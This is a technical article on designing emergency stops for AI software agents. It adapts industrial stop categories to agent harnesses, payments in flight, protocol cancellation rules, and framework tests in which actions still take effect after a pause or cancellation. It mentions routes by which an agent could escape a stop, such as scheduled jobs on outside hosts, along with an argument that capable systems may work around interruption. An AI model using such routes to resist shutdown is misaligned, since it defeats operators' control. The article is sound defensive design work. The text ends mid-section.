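# Designing emergency stop functions for autonomous software agents

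## What an emergency stop is, and how a software agent acts

An emergency stop is a function that halts a hazardous process when a person takes one simple action, usually pressing a red button. Industrial standards require it to override every other function of the machine. They also specify exactly how the machine comes to rest, what condition it must reach, and how a person resets the stop afterwards.

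A software agent is a program in which a language model, a system that produces text, chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. Companies now let agents pay bills, change databases and deploy new code, and an operator may have to stop one quickly. The emergency stop rules for machines can offer guidance, but they were developed for motors and moving parts, whereas many of an agent's actions take effect on computers that belong to somebody else. Some of the rules may not work for agents, so each needs to be tested separately.

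### Definition and purpose

ISO 13850, the International Organization for Standardization's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines an emergency stop as a function intended to avert or reduce hazards to people and "damage to machinery or to work in progress". "A single human action" must be enough to start it.

The first part of the definition covers more than physical injury. An agent that pays the wrong suppliers injures nobody, but it does spoil work in progress, so the definition fits fairly well. The standard covers only machinery and doesn't bind anyone who builds a software agent, but it is useful for software as a list of questions that engineers have already had to answer. The second part rules out many things a software team might call a stop. A command that needs the right process number takes more than one action, and so does a request to another team or a dialogue box with two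 confirmations.

ISO also requires that the operator not have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button. The designer must consider them in advance, so that the hazardous operations end without creating new hazards or requiring anyone to intervene afterwards. This is a demanding rule for software. A stop button is hardly an emergency stop if the operator must find out which payments have gone through before daring to press it.

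The standard distinguishes the emergency stop device, which is the control a person operates by hand, from the emergency stop equipment, which is the whole chain of safety-related parts, from input through processing to output, that stops the machine. A red button on a web page is therefore only a device, and it provides an emergency stop only if the parts connected to it stop the agent.

The definition does not require the machine to be broken. The previous edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), listed normal operation as a source of hazard, along with malfunction, human error and unacceptable properties of the material in the machine. In office work, a forged invoice is much like unacceptable material, because an agent that is given one can do harm even while running exactly as its programmers intended.

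ISO's *Safety of machinery. Emergency stop function. Principles for design* (2015) is the third edition of the standard. No later edition had replaced it by August 2026, when the British Standards Institution's catalogue still listed it as current and under review. This routine review takes place every five years. In June 2026, ISO's page for the standard gave its status as stage 90.60, which means that a review has closed (ISO, 2015). ISO had not recorded a decision to revise the standard (stage 90.92) or confirm it (stage 90.93), and its catalogue of machinery standards listed no draft of a successor.

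### A backup to other protection

ISO classes the emergency stop as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it as a substitute for guards and other safety functions. The European Union's Machinery Regulation likewise makes it a backup to other safeguards. *E-Stop*, a guide from the industrial sensor maker Leuze, ranks the stop below technical protection and changes to the machine's construction because a person has to trigger it. That person has to be present, notice the danger, understand it and reach the button, whereas a fixed guard over a blade works even when nobody is looking.

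Agents can have equivalents of the guard. The bank can issue a credential that permits payments only up to a certain sum, the company can keep a list of approved suppliers, and a second person can be required to approve anything above a threshold. These measures work even when nobody is watching the agent, so they should be the main protection, with the stop button as a backup.

Some machines do not need an emergency stop. ISO exempts machines where a stop would not reduce the risk, as well as hand-held and hand-operated machines. Under the EU Machinery Regulation, the first exemption applies if the device would not shorten the stopping time or would not enable the special measures the risk requires. In Britain, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (1998) do not require an employer to provide an emergency control where the nature of the hazard and the time the ordinary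 control takes to stop the equipment make one unnecessary. The EU regulation separately requires that hand-held tools present no risk of running on after the operator lets go of the handles. They are probably exempt because letting go already stops them.

These exemptions all depend only on what pressing the button would achieve. Agents could conceivably have a similar exemption, since some tasks do more harm if stopped halfway than if finished.

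### Other stops with similar names

People most often confuse the emergency stop with emergency switching off. *Emergency switching-off* (2022), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, defines it as opening a switch to remove electric power from an installation and so avert or alleviate a hazardous situation. *What's the difference between emergency stop and emergency switching off?*, a guide from the electrical equipment manufacturer Eaton, uses the European standard EN 60204 to distinguish the two. Switching off protects people from electrical risks such as shock, while an emergency stop ends a dangerous process or movement.

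Leuze shows that stopping a machine's motion is different from removing its energy. A control system can hold a drive safely at standstill while the voltage stays on. Shutting off the compressed air to a vertical axis without a brake removes the energy, but the axis then falls under its own weight. Switching off an agent's server can fail in a similar way, because the bank continues to process a payment order it has already received.

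A sensor or a rule triggers a protective stop without a human decision, for example when somebody walks through a light beam in front of a robot. The OPC Foundation, an industry body that publishes data standards for automation, takes its definition from ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots. Under that definition, a protective stop ends motion for safeguarding purposes and retains the programme logic so that a restart is easy. The OPC Foundation notes that the 2011 edition of the standard required every robot to have at least one protective stop function to which builders could connect external protective devices. The 2025 edition, ISO's *Robotics*, has separate clauses for the emergency stop, the protective stop and the normal stop. In a software agent, a rule that halts all payments once the day's total passes a ceiling would be a protective stop. Such a rule acts quickly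 and does not depend on anyone staying alert, but it catches only the problems that somebody foresaw when writing it, so the emergency stop is needed for the others.

An operator uses an ordinary stop at the end of a shift. The EU regulation on EUR-Lex calls this a normal stop and requires it to bring the machine safely to a complete halt, after which the energy supply to the moving parts is cut off. The equivalent for an agent is an instruction to finish the current job and take no new one. Operators will use this command far more often than the emergency stop, but it is suitable only when finishing the current job is harmless, which may be in doubt in an emergency.

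A paused agent keeps its memory, its place in the task and its working credentials, so a single command can start it acting again. That command could come from a scheduler or a retry routine as easily as from a person. The most similar industrial function is what the same regulation calls an operational stop, which leaves the energy supply on. Because the supply stays on, the manufacturer must monitor and maintain the stopped condition.

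People use "kill switch" loosely, for ending a process, withdrawing a password, disabling a feature for all customers or cutting the power to a building. An emergency stop needs exact rules for who may use it, what happens to work in progress and how to turn the system back on, and the term "kill switch" does not specify any of these.

### The parts of a software agent

An agent that acts on the world involves three things: a model, a harness and an outside service. The model receives text and returns text, which can include tool calls, or requests in a fixed format to perform some operation. The harness is an ordinary program that runs the model, holds the credentials and carries out the tool calls. The outside service is a bank, a mail server, a database or anything else that accepts requests from other programs.

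One payment goes through these parts in order:

1. The harness sends the model its instructions, the invoice and a list of the tools available.
2. The model returns a short piece of text that names the payment tool and gives the amount, the supplier's account and a reference.
3. The harness reads that text, checks that it has the right form, adds the bank credential and sends the request over the network.
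4. The bank checks the credential and the balance, makes the change in its own records and sends back a reply.
5. The harness adds the reply to the text that the model will receive next, and the loop begins again.

The second step changes nothing outside the harness. The model's output is a string of characters in the computer's memory, and if the harness discards it, no money moves. The proposal can take effect only at the third step, because the bank acts on a valid request with a valid credential, regardless of whether a model, a clerk or a spreadsheet produced it.

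A stop in the harness does not depend on the model complying or even working properly. Instructing the model to stop is much less reliable, since the instruction is more text for the model to process and the next output may not comply. But the harness can stop everything the agent does only while every action has to pass through it. An agent with permission to write and run its own programs can leave a scheduled job on another machine, and that job can run without the model or the harness.

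Programmers call a change that an agent makes outside its own memory a side effect, even when the change is the purpose of the job. Making a payment, sending an e-mail and deleting a record are all side effects. An emergency stop has to control side effects, whereas an operator can interrupt the agent's other steps, such as reading an invoice, comparing two prices or drafting a message, at any moment and lose only some computing time.

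ISO uses the term "machine actuator" for the power mechanism that produces motion, such as a motor or a hydraulic cylinder. In a factory, the button, the controller and the motor usually belong to one machine with one owner, and the stop circuit reaches all the way to the motor. The payment above fits this comparison less well, because the bank's own system produces the effect. The agent's operator can stop sending requests to that system but cannot stop the system itself, so cutting off the harness after the third step leaves the payment order in place.

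### Four workers paying invoices

For example, a hypothetical company uses an agent to pay supplier invoices. Four workers run in parallel, each going through the loop on its own invoices. For each invoice, a worker pays the supplier through the bank's interface (the set of requests the bank accepts from other programs), marks the invoice as paid in the company's ledger, and emails the supplier to announce the payment.

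The four workers together perform two actions a second. If the load is even, each worker completes an action every two seconds and an invoice every six, so together they settle forty invoices a minute. An employee who needs ten seconds to notice a problem and reach the button lets twenty more actions through, six or seven of them payments, which is reason enough to treat the stop as a backup.

At the moment when the employee presses the stop, the workers stand as follows.

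| Worker | Payment | Ledger | E-mail to supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Not yet sent | Not updated | Not sent |
| B | Sent, no reply | Not updated | Not sent |
| C | Paid | Not updated | Not sent |
| D | Paid | Updated | Not sent |

Worker A has made no changes related to its invoice. If the harness discards the pending request, the invoice stays unpaid and the ledger correctly shows this.

Worker B has an action in flight, meaning that it has sent the action but has not yet received the result. The bank may have already paid, it may be about to pay, or the request may have been lost. The harness can't tell which, because it has received no reply in any of these cases.

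With worker C, the money has left the account but the ledger still lists the invoice as open, so any person or other agent who relies on the ledger has reason to pay it again. With worker D, the bank and the ledger agree, and only a courtesy to the supplier is missing.

Ending all four processes at that instant would stop the workers in the same way but leave four different situations. The operator might then have to find out whether a worker's action had taken place. A motor may be turning fast or slowly when its power is cut, but its operator does not have to check whether it has turned.

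Four requirements from industrial practice bear on what should happen to these workers:

- Stop category: on the basis of a risk assessment, the designer must choose between cutting power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop before cutting it.
- Safe state: the stop must leave the machine in a condition free of hazards, without creating new ones on the way and without further human help.
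- Priority: the emergency stop must override all other functions in every operating mode, yet leave other protective functions intact.
- Reset: the stop must hold until a person deliberately clears it, and clearing it must not start the machine.

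## Stop categories: cutting power at once or stopping under control

Cutting the power may look like the quickest way to stop a machine, but a heavy roller will go on turning and a raised load may fall. Designers therefore have three kinds of stop to choose from. *EN 60204-1* (2018), the European edition of the international standard IEC 60204-1 on the electrical equipment of machines, defines them by what happens to the power of the actuators:

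- Stop category 0 is "stopping by immediate removal of power to the machine actuators", which the standard also calls an uncontrolled stop.
- Stop category 1 is a controlled stop. The actuators keep their power until the machine has come to rest and then lose it.
- Stop category 2 is a controlled stop after which the actuators still have power.

On many machines, the drive, the electronic unit that powers a motor, also stops it. A separate standard, IEC 61800-5-2, defines a safety function for each stop category. *International standard EN / IEC 61800-5-2*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, pairs category 0 with safe torque off (STO), category 1 with safe stop 1 (SS1) and category 2 with safe stop 2 (SS2).

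Safe torque off removes the motor's turning force, so the motor coasts. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* (2024), an article by a controls engineer, gives fire as a case for category 0, because people have to get out at once. Safe stop 1 brakes the motor before removing the turning force. One of the article's examples is a high-speed printing press, which would damage its plates and paper if it did not slow down under control. Safe stop 2 brakes the motor and then, as *Safe motion standard EN 61800-5-2* explains, actively holds it in position. This suits a machine in manual mode whose operator wants to move it a short distance on command.

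### Why an emergency stop removes the power

With one exception, *EN 60204-1* requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, probably because a motor that still has power can move again if the control system fails or receives a stray command, and somebody may by then have a hand in the machine. In the first edition of ISO's emergency stop standard, published in 1996, both categories include removing the power source, for example by switching off an electric motor, declutching the moving parts or blocking the fluid supply to a ram.

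The designer chooses between the two categories through a risk assessment, which compares what can go wrong with each. For a spinning mass, the main danger of category 0 is the time it takes to coast to a stop. A mass with moment of inertia *I*, turning at angular speed *ω*, comes to rest under a constant braking torque *τ* after a time *t* = *Iω*/*τ*. If friction supplies 5 newton metres and the motor can brake with 50, keeping the power on stops the mass in a tenth of the time. ABB's *Product manual* (2023) for one of its robot arms prescribes category 1 for nearly all safety functions because braking with the motor gives the shortest stopping distance without overloading the structure, and because that distance does not vary with the condition of the brake. ABB reserves category 0 for technical faults and for a robot that moves when it should be standing still.

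Without power, only a brake holds up a hanging load. DGUV's *Gravity-loaded axes* (2021), guidance from the German accident insurers, warns that wear or oil can weaken that brake until the load descends. DGUV prefers category 1 for emergency stops where the risk assessment permits it, because the motor then stops the load and the brake only has to hold it. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) rejects category 0 for a two-legged robot because it would fall over if its power were cut at once.

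The weakness of Category 1 is that it needs a working controller. Schneider Electric warns that its drives do not monitor the controlled part of the stop, which may fail during a power cut or after an error. The company therefore requires an external safety switch with a time delay. After the delay, the switch cuts power to the motor whether or not the controller has brought it to rest.

### What counts as power for an agent

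According to a note in *EN 60204-1*, removing power need not mean disconnecting the machine from the mains, because it can be enough to remove the power that produces a torque or force. For an agent, the equivalent is removing something it needs to produce a side effect. To pay a supplier, a worker in the invoice example needs a running program, a credential that the bank accepts and a network connection to the bank. An operator could remove any of these by killing the process, revoking the credential or blocking outgoing traffic.

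The three measures have different gaps. The table assumes that each takes full effect at once and that the operator uses it alone.

| Activity when the operator acts | Kill the agent's process | Revoke its bank credential | Block the company's outgoing traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A's payment, not yet sent | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| A separate tool process that sends payments | May continue | Stops | Stops |
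| A scheduled job at an outside host, using the same credential | Continues | Stops | Continues |
| An upload to a website that asks for no credential | Stops | Continues | Stops |
| Deletion of files on the agent's own machine | Stops | Continues | Continues |
| Worker B's payment order, already at the bank | Continues | Continues | Continues |

Killing an agent's process can leave other processes running, even though it seems closest to pulling out the plug. A harness often starts a tool as a separate process, which may not stop when the harness does. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) interrupted a desktop harness from the keyboard while it was running a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command finished and completed its side effect. When the harness's engine stopped, the command stopped too in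 all three runs, but Joshi saw tool processes keep running after a crash in other harnesses. This was a small test of one program, but it shows that a message such as "aborted" does not prove that a command has stopped. Many servers also run a supervisor, a program that restarts whatever has crashed, so a killed agent may soon be working again.

Revocation takes effect at the outside service, so it also applies to copies of the agent that the operator does not know about. It has little effect on actions that need no credential or a different one, and it may take time to reach every service. *Kill switches for autonomous AI agents*, a guide on a personal website, advises against relying on identity revocation alone because many agents may share the same infrastructure credentials. If the invoice workers used the same bank credential as the payroll system, revoking it would stop the wages too,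 and an operator who knew this would hesitate to press the button. Each agent should therefore have its own credential. The company should also separate permission to pay from permission to read the account, because someone will have to ask the bank what happened to worker B's payment.

A company can block traffic on its own network without waiting for the bank. But blocking traffic in both directions also keeps out the bank's replies, including one that would have shown whether worker B's payment went through. The credentials also stay valid, and queued requests may go out as soon as somebody lifts the block.

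### Three categories for software

A software category 0 should revoke the agent's authority and cut its connection at the same time. These two steps together stop four of the six activities in the table. If the agent can also damage files on its own machine, the stop has to suspend the process or remove its permission to write. None of these measures can stop the remaining activity, the order already at the bank. The technology publisher TechTarget describes a similar "hard stop", which ends the agent's network connections and running containers and revokes its keys.

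This does not require killing the process. Schneider Electric points out that a category 0 stop with safe torque off does not require interrupting the supply voltage, and the drive's electronics can stay on while the motor has no turning force. A suspended agent without credentials or a connection is in a similar state. Its memory survives, so an investigator can see which invoices the workers were handling and what they had sent.

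A software category 1 stop allows a limited time to finish or hand over the current work and then revokes everything. Servers already have something close to it. On Unix-like systems, a service manager first sends a program a termination signal. The program can catch this signal, refuse new requests, finish the open ones and close its files. If it is still running when a grace period ends, the manager sends a second signal, which the program cannot catch or ignore, and the operating system kills it. Administrators can change the default grace period.

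Like Schneider Electric's external switch, this sequence has a final cut that does not depend on the program's cooperation. It would need two changes to serve as an agent's emergency stop. It stops only the computation, so the emergency stop must add revocation and a block. The grace period must also be set according to the harm the agent can do in that time, whereas an ordinary server's setting may reflect only how long its requests take.

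A grace period of six seconds is enough for the invoice workers if the bank replies on time. Each action takes two seconds. Worker A discards its unsent payment. Worker B may need six seconds: two for the bank's reply, two for the ledger and two for the e-mail. Worker C needs four seconds and worker D two. In total, the workers carry out five further actions, none of them a payment. Without the e-mails, they would need only four seconds and make two ledger entries. If they carried on as usual for six seconds, they would complete twelve actions, about four of them payments. A grace period must therefore come with a list of the actions that the harness may still perform.

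Ordinary code can do this without the model. After a payment, the harness already has the invoice number and the amount, so it can write the ledger entry itself. Joshi's rule for harnesses is stricter. Once a harness has accepted a stop, it may not start any tool or send the model a new request. Category 1 has to relax the ban on tools for a few listed actions, but it can keep the ban on requests to the model.

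The software equivalent of a category 2 stop is a pause, which leaves the process, the credentials and the connection in place. This is convenient when an operator wants to look at a puzzling invoice and then let the work continue. TechTarget calls a similar measure a "soft pause", which suspends one thread or queue of transactions without crashing the agent or the systems it depends on.

### Whether a pause may count as an emergency stop

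An exception in *EN 60204-1* supports accepting a pause. A machine may keep its power after an emergency stop if removing it would create additional risks, provided that something monitors the standstill and removes the power safely if the machine moves. The humanoid robot is an example of a machine that needs this exception. For agents, a pause also loses little work, so an operator who is only half sure that something is wrong will use it sooner than a button that destroys an afternoon's work. An early pause may prevent more harm than a late hard stop.

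The sensor maker wenglor's glossary entry *Stop Category* rules out category 2 for shutdown in the event of danger, and JVL's manual *Integrated Servo Motors MAC050*, based on an older edition of the standard, gives the choice as category 0 or 1. A more serious objection is that agent software often keeps acting while paused. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) finds that more than one agent framework, the kind of toolkit from which companies build harnesses, violates the assumption that an agent has no controlled side effects while its run is paused, cancelled or timed out. For example, one action can wait for a person's approval while a parallel action from the same run goes ahead.

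The exception for machines also relies on monitoring, which works less well for payments. A motor that starts to creep may travel only a few millimetres before the monitor cuts its power, but an agent that starts to act during a pause may send a complete payment as its first action, before the monitor detects anything. The monitor would have to hold each request until it had checked that the run was not paused.

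A plain pause button should therefore not count as an emergency stop. It could qualify under the standard's exception if revoking the agent's credentials would be dangerous, if a component outside the harness blocked every side effect during the pause, and if that component revoked the credentials as soon as the agent attempted one. Few office agents are dangerous to cut off suddenly, as a walking robot is. For most of them, a company can offer the pause as a separate button that operators can use freely when in doubt.

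### Graceful or immediate by default

People who agree that a stop must end in revocation still disagree about how soon revocation should come. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems within their rules, favours a graceful stop in most cases. The system first reduces its speed and autonomy. It then continues its current action to a safe intermediate point, such as setting down a load, and tries to hand over control. If the handover takes too long, the system makes a category 1 or category 2 stop. Only a breach of a hard safety limit may trigger a category 0 stop regardless of the task. In support, *ARC-2* cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires that high-risk systems can "come to a halt in a safe state".

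The opposite view is that a faulty agent should be stopped at once. *Agentic AI Without a Kill Switch Is a Safety Incident* (2026), a blog post on industrial control systems, demands "no graceful shutdown logic controlled by AI" and no negotiation or delay. Perez (2026) makes a stronger case in *The Law of Stop*, arguing that a sufficiently capable system may work around an attempt to interrupt it. A grace period would give such a system warning and time to act.

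A category 1 stop can meet the blog post's demand if ordinary code carries out the last steps and an outside timer ends them, so that the agent has no control over the shutdown. The remaining dispute is whether finishing the current work does less harm than abandoning it, which depends on the work.

A Category 0 stop is clearly right when an agent is leaking data. If the agent is uploading customer records to an outside website at 200 records a second, a 30-second delay would expose another 6,000 records, and nobody benefits from letting the upload finish. Blocking outgoing traffic matters most because the website may accept uploads without a credential. Revocation of the agent's credentials should follow at once in case a copy of the agent is running elsewhere. TechTarget likewise recommends isolating an agent that is leaking data and preventing it from making further queries.

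A half-finished database migration is the standard example of how an immediate stop can do harm. Suppose an agent is converting a million customer addresses to a new format and the operator presses the stop button after 400,000. If the conversion is a single transaction, which the database applies completely or not at all, an immediate stop does little harm because the database discards the unfinished work and keeps the old addresses. If the agent saves the addresses in batches of a thousand, the stop leaves two formats in one table, and a billing program that can read only one of them may print the wrong addresses.

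But a short grace period doesn't solve this problem, because the table still holds two formats after the agent finishes its current batch. Finishing the entire migration could take an hour, which is too long for an emergency stop. The designer has to prepare for interruption beforehand, for instance by making the billing program accept both formats until the migration is over. If the program does this and each batch is its own transaction, an immediate stop is nearly as harmless as a graceful one. A grace period helps most when a few quick steps belong together but cannot share a transaction, like worker C's payment at the bank and the matching entry in the company's ledger.

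The migration itself may also be the emergency. If the agent is overwriting good addresses with wrong ones, every further batch adds to the damage. An operator who presses the button can't be expected to explain which kind of migration it is, so the designer has to decide beforehand how the agent will stop. ISO lists the choice of stop category and a predetermined shutdown sequence among the means of stopping a machine appropriately.

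An agent's designer can use both kinds of stop. One press could immediately block uploads and new payments and cut off the migration, but let the harness keep its permission to write to the ledger for six more seconds. Immediate revocation would then be the default, and an action would get a grace period only if the designer had shown in advance that finishing it is quick and does less harm than leaving it undone.

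## Actions already under way when the stop arrives

Neither an immediate nor a graceful stop can recall the payment order that worker B has already sent to the bank. A stop's effect on an action depends on how far the action has progressed.

### Five stages of a payment

The model proposes a payment, and the harness sends the request to the bank. The bank accepts the request once it has checked it and queued it for processing, and commits the payment when it changes the balances in its records. Finally, the bank acknowledges the payment with a reply that reaches the harness.

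| Stage | Where the payment is | What a stop can do | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | In the harness | Discard it | A |
| Sent | On the network | Ask the bank to refuse it on arrival | Possibly B |
| Accepted | In the bank's queue | Ask the bank to withdraw it | Possibly B |
| Committed | In the bank's records | Nothing to the payment itself | Possibly B |
| Acknowledged | In the bank's records, with a reply at the harness | Nothing, but it can report the payment as done | C and D |

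The harness can stop only worker A's payment on its own. Worker B's payment may be at any of the three middle stages. For workers C and D, a stop can still prevent the ledger entry or e-mail that comes next, but the company would have to start a new action, such as requesting a refund, to get the money back.

The commit point is the moment after which the sender alone can no longer withdraw an action. *Stop Means Stop*, whose measurements of agent frameworks come later in this section, gives the examples of handing over an e-mail for delivery and sending the request that captures a payment. The timing depends on the service. If a bank offers no way to withdraw a payment order, the commit point is the moment of sending, even if the order then sits in a queue for an hour. If the bank promises to honour any withdrawal that arrives before processing starts, the commit point is the start of processing.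 A company can therefore keep its stop button effective for longer by choosing services with a late commit point.

According to *Cancel task*, a documentation page from the defence technology company Anduril, the system immediately cancels any task it has not yet sent to an agent. Once it has sent a task, it can only forward the cancellation to the agent, which decides whether to cancel and must report its decision.

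Online purchases can have a later commit point. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Checkout lifecycle*, part of a set of rules for agents that buy from shops, divides a purchase into states. The purchase is "in progress" once payment processing begins and "completed" once the payment has succeeded and an order exists. The buyer's agent can cancel in any state before completion, after which the shop returns an error. A stop can therefore still cancel a purchase after the agent has done most of the work on it, although a cancellation sent during payment processing may arrive too late.

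Some actions have several commit points. A card payment often begins with an authorisation, which reserves the money, and ends with a capture, which takes it. A stop between the two leaves the reservation in place. *Stop Means Stop* treats each phase as a separate action and suggests that the phase nobody can revoke should normally require human approval.

### Why silence proves nothing

Worker B's harness cannot determine from a missing reply whether the bank has paid, so any rule that infers the outcome from that alone will sometimes be wrong. Waiting longer helps only if the network and the bank guarantee a maximum delay.

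Further confirmations can't solve the problem, as a thought experiment called the Two Generals problem shows. Two generals are camped on opposite sides of a city and will win only if they attack together. Their messengers have to cross enemy ground, where any of them may be captured. The first general proposes an attack at dawn but won't risk attacking without a confirmation. The second sends one but can't know whether it arrived, so he wants the first to confirm receiving it.

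Adding more messages never guarantees a joint attack. If some exchange of messages did, there would be a shortest one that did. Its last message might get lost, and the general who sent it cannot tell, so he must attack either way. The other general must then attack even without the message, or the first would be attacking alone. The generals could therefore leave out the last message, which contradicts the exchange being the shortest. This argument does not rule out an exchange with no messages, but that is no use to generals who have not yet agreed on a time.

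The harness is in a slightly better position than the generals, because the bank can pay without knowing whether the harness will receive its reply, and a reply that does arrive shows whether the payment was made. But no number of confirmations can guarantee that the operator and the bank agree about the payment at the moment of the stop. In practice most replies arrive, so there may be few unknown cases, but an emergency stop can add to them if it cuts the connection the replies would have used.

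An accurate stop report therefore has to list each action as "done", "not done" or "unknown". The four workers have twelve actions in total. At the moment of the stop, three are done (two payments and worker D's ledger entry), eight are not done, and worker B's payment is unknown. If the screen shows only "stopped", the operator can't see that worker B's payment is unresolved, and if it shows the payment as "failed", somebody may pay the supplier again. If the bank carries out the payment after the operator has read that the run has stopped, the payment is an orphaned action.

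### Settling the unknown cases

An idempotency key is a label that the sender attaches to an action so that the receiver can recognise a repeated request. The harness might label worker B's payment with the invoice number. The bank stores the label with the result, and if a second request arrives with the same label, it returns the stored result instead of paying again. *Agentic Commerce*, documentation from the software vendor Chipp, describes this behaviour for purchases, where a repeated key returns the existing checkout session instead of creating a duplicate. Shopify requires agents to send a key when they complete or cancel a checkout.

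Repeating the request is the usual way to recover from a lost connection, but it can be the wrong thing to do after an emergency stop. If the bank never received worker B's first request, the repeat will make the payment. The operator will then know that the money has gone, but they may have pressed the button to prevent such payments, for example because the agent was paying forged invoices.

After a stop, the harness should send a status query, which only reads what happened to the action with a given label. The query needs only read access to the account, which the stop should have left in place.

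If the bank answers that it has paid, the outcome is settled. The answer "no such payment" is less conclusive, because the request may still be on its way. One remedy is to put an expiry time in every payment request. If the bank refuses requests that are more than 60 seconds old, a query made safely after that time gives a final answer. Another is to send a cancellation that names the key, provided that the bank records the key as cancelled and refuses any payment request that arrives with it later. Both remedies need the bank's cooperation, so the company has to arrange them before it lets the agent make payments.

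Keys work only if a repeated step gets the same key as the original. *Stop Means Stop* compares three methods of creating them. A developer can build the key from the purpose of the action, for instance the word "refund" and the order number, or the software can compute a short fingerprint from the details of the request. Both kinds of key stay the same when the program repeats a step with the same details. The third method uses the identifier that an agent framework gives to each call. Some frameworks may issue a new identifier when they repeat a step, and the bank would then treat the repeat as a new payment.

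The opposite mistake is to give two different actions the same key, so that the service refuses the second as a duplicate. For example, a key computed from only the supplier and the amount would be the same for two equal monthly payments. Including the invoice number would prevent this. This mistake is the safer of the two, since somebody will notice a missed payment sooner than a double payment.

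### What agent protocols promise about cancellation

Harnesses increasingly call external services through shared protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines how a harness calls tools, and the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A) defines how one agent hands a task to another. Both let the sender request a cancellation but don't guarantee that the work will stop.

Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), part of the MCP revision of 28 July 2026, sets out the rules for ordinary calls. In such documents, "must" is binding, "should" permits exceptions for good reason and "may" leaves the choice open. A server that receives a cancellation should stop the work and should not send a response. It may ignore the cancellation if it does not know the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it, and it does not have to tell the client which of these applies. The cancellation can arrive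 after the server has finished and even replied. Both sides must handle such cases "gracefully", and the client should ignore any response that arrives after it has cancelled.

The rule that a client should discard replies to a cancelled call is a poor one for an emergency stop, though it suits a chat window, where a late answer would only confuse the user. Suppose the harness cancels worker B's call and half a second later receives a message that the payment went through. If the harness follows the rule and discards the message, the payment's outcome stays unknown. Since the rule is only a "should", a harness can reasonably depart from it after a stop by keeping late replies away from the model but adding them to the operator's report.

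The harness can do less about a server that sends nothing. The *Cancellation* page for Model Context Protocol's Ruby toolkit explains that the toolkit gives a tool a token to check periodically so that it can exit early, but does not force the tool's code to stop. If the tool returns after the cancellation, the server suppresses its response. A payment tool that never checks the token could therefore pay the supplier without the harness ever being notified.

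When the connection runs over the web, the client cancels a call by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. Blocking the company's traffic, which is part of a software category 0 stop, can therefore cancel open calls once the servers detect the lost connection, with the same exceptions.

Long jobs follow separate rules under the Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension, which lets a server answer a call with a task identifier. The client uses the identifier to request the status and eventually the result. The server must acknowledge a cancellation, but it is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working after the acknowledgement, and it may end as completed. If an operator's screen turned green on acknowledgement, that would confirm only that the server had received the cancellation request.

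Under the extension, the server decides call by call whether to create a task, and the client must not use the ordinary cancellation message for tasks, so the harness has to track which open calls are tasks. The client may also delete everything it knows about a task as soon as it has sent the cancellation, but a harness that did so would lose the identifier it needs to query the task's status. The extension's advice for crashes is more suitable for a stop. Clients should save task identifiers to durable storage so that they can keep querying after a restart.

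A2A gives the operator more information. Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the server attempts to cancel the task, but "success is not guaranteed", because the task may have ended or reached a stage at which the server does not support cancellation. The server returns the task's updated state, or a specific error if it can no longer cancel the task. Both responses describe the task, not its side effects. Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling an A2A task tells developers to expect no more updates about the task, but does not mention any e-mails the task may already have sent.

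Version 2 of the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors with coding agents, has the clearest rule for late cancellations. If the request has already finished, or the receiver does not cancel it, the receiver sends its normal response. If the receiver does cancel the request, it sends a response or an error code that indicates the cancellation. The sender can therefore tell whether the request was cancelled, as long as the reply arrives.

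An operator who queries a task's status and gets "task not found" from an A2A server must not assume that the task wasn't done. The identifier may be wrong, the task may have expired, or the server may have completed the task and then deleted it. For security reasons, servers also should not distinguish between a task that doesn't exist and one that the client has no permission to see.

The gap is worse when the first reply gets lost. In both protocols, the server creates the task identifier and sends it in that reply, so a client that never receives it can't look up the task directly. An A2A client can list its tasks and look for one that changed in the seconds before the stop. An MCP client no longer can, because the July revision removed the method for listing tasks, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. An idempotency key avoids this problem because the sender creates it before sending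 the request. A2A servers may use a message's identifier to detect duplicates, but they don't have to, so a company that wants idempotency keys has to make sure that each tool or remote agent supports them.

### Stops that leave the framework running

Worker B's payment had left the harness before the operator pressed the button. A more awkward problem is a framework that lets further actions take effect after it has reported a pause, a cancellation or a timeout. Sajjad Khan, an independent researcher, measured how often this happens in *Stop Means Stop*, using releases that were current in July 2026. He first set out what an operator would expect of a stop in four clauses:

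1. While a run waits for a human decision, none of its controlled actions takes effect.
2. An action that the human rejects never takes effect.
3. After a run resumes, each action takes effect at most once.
4. Once the caller has seen a cancellation or a timeout, no further action of the run takes effect.

The third clause concerns restarting and belongs with the rules on reset.

Khan acknowledges that this contract is only implied, so a framework's maintainers could object that they never promised it. He infers it from function names, advice to developers and documentation such as that of LangGraph, a widely used framework, which describes pausing the whole workflow until outside input arrives. He therefore calls the problem a mismatch between expectation and behaviour and leaves it to the maintainers to decide what counts as a bug. That decision makes little difference to an operator who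 rejects a refund after the customer has already received it.

Khan tested the frameworks without a language model, because the functions under test are part of the ordinary software around the model and a model would only have added randomness. Each test was a very small workflow with fixed steps. The tool wrote a log entry at exactly its commit point instead of causing a real side effect. Khan decided before each test what would count as a violation, and obtained the same verdicts in at least three separate computing environments.

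| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action after cancellation | Action after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Took effect | Took effect on a worker thread | Took effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Took effect | Took effect on a worker thread | Did not take effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Took effect | Took effect on a worker thread | Took effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Took effect | Took effect on a worker thread | Did not take effect |
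| CrewAI | No approval before the action | Took effect on a worker thread | Took effect before the framework reported the timeout |
| LangGraph.js | Took effect | Took effect | Took effect |

#### Approval pauses

Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but all five let a parallel action go ahead during the pause. The sixth, CrewAI, takes human feedback only after the tool has run, so it had no such pause to test.

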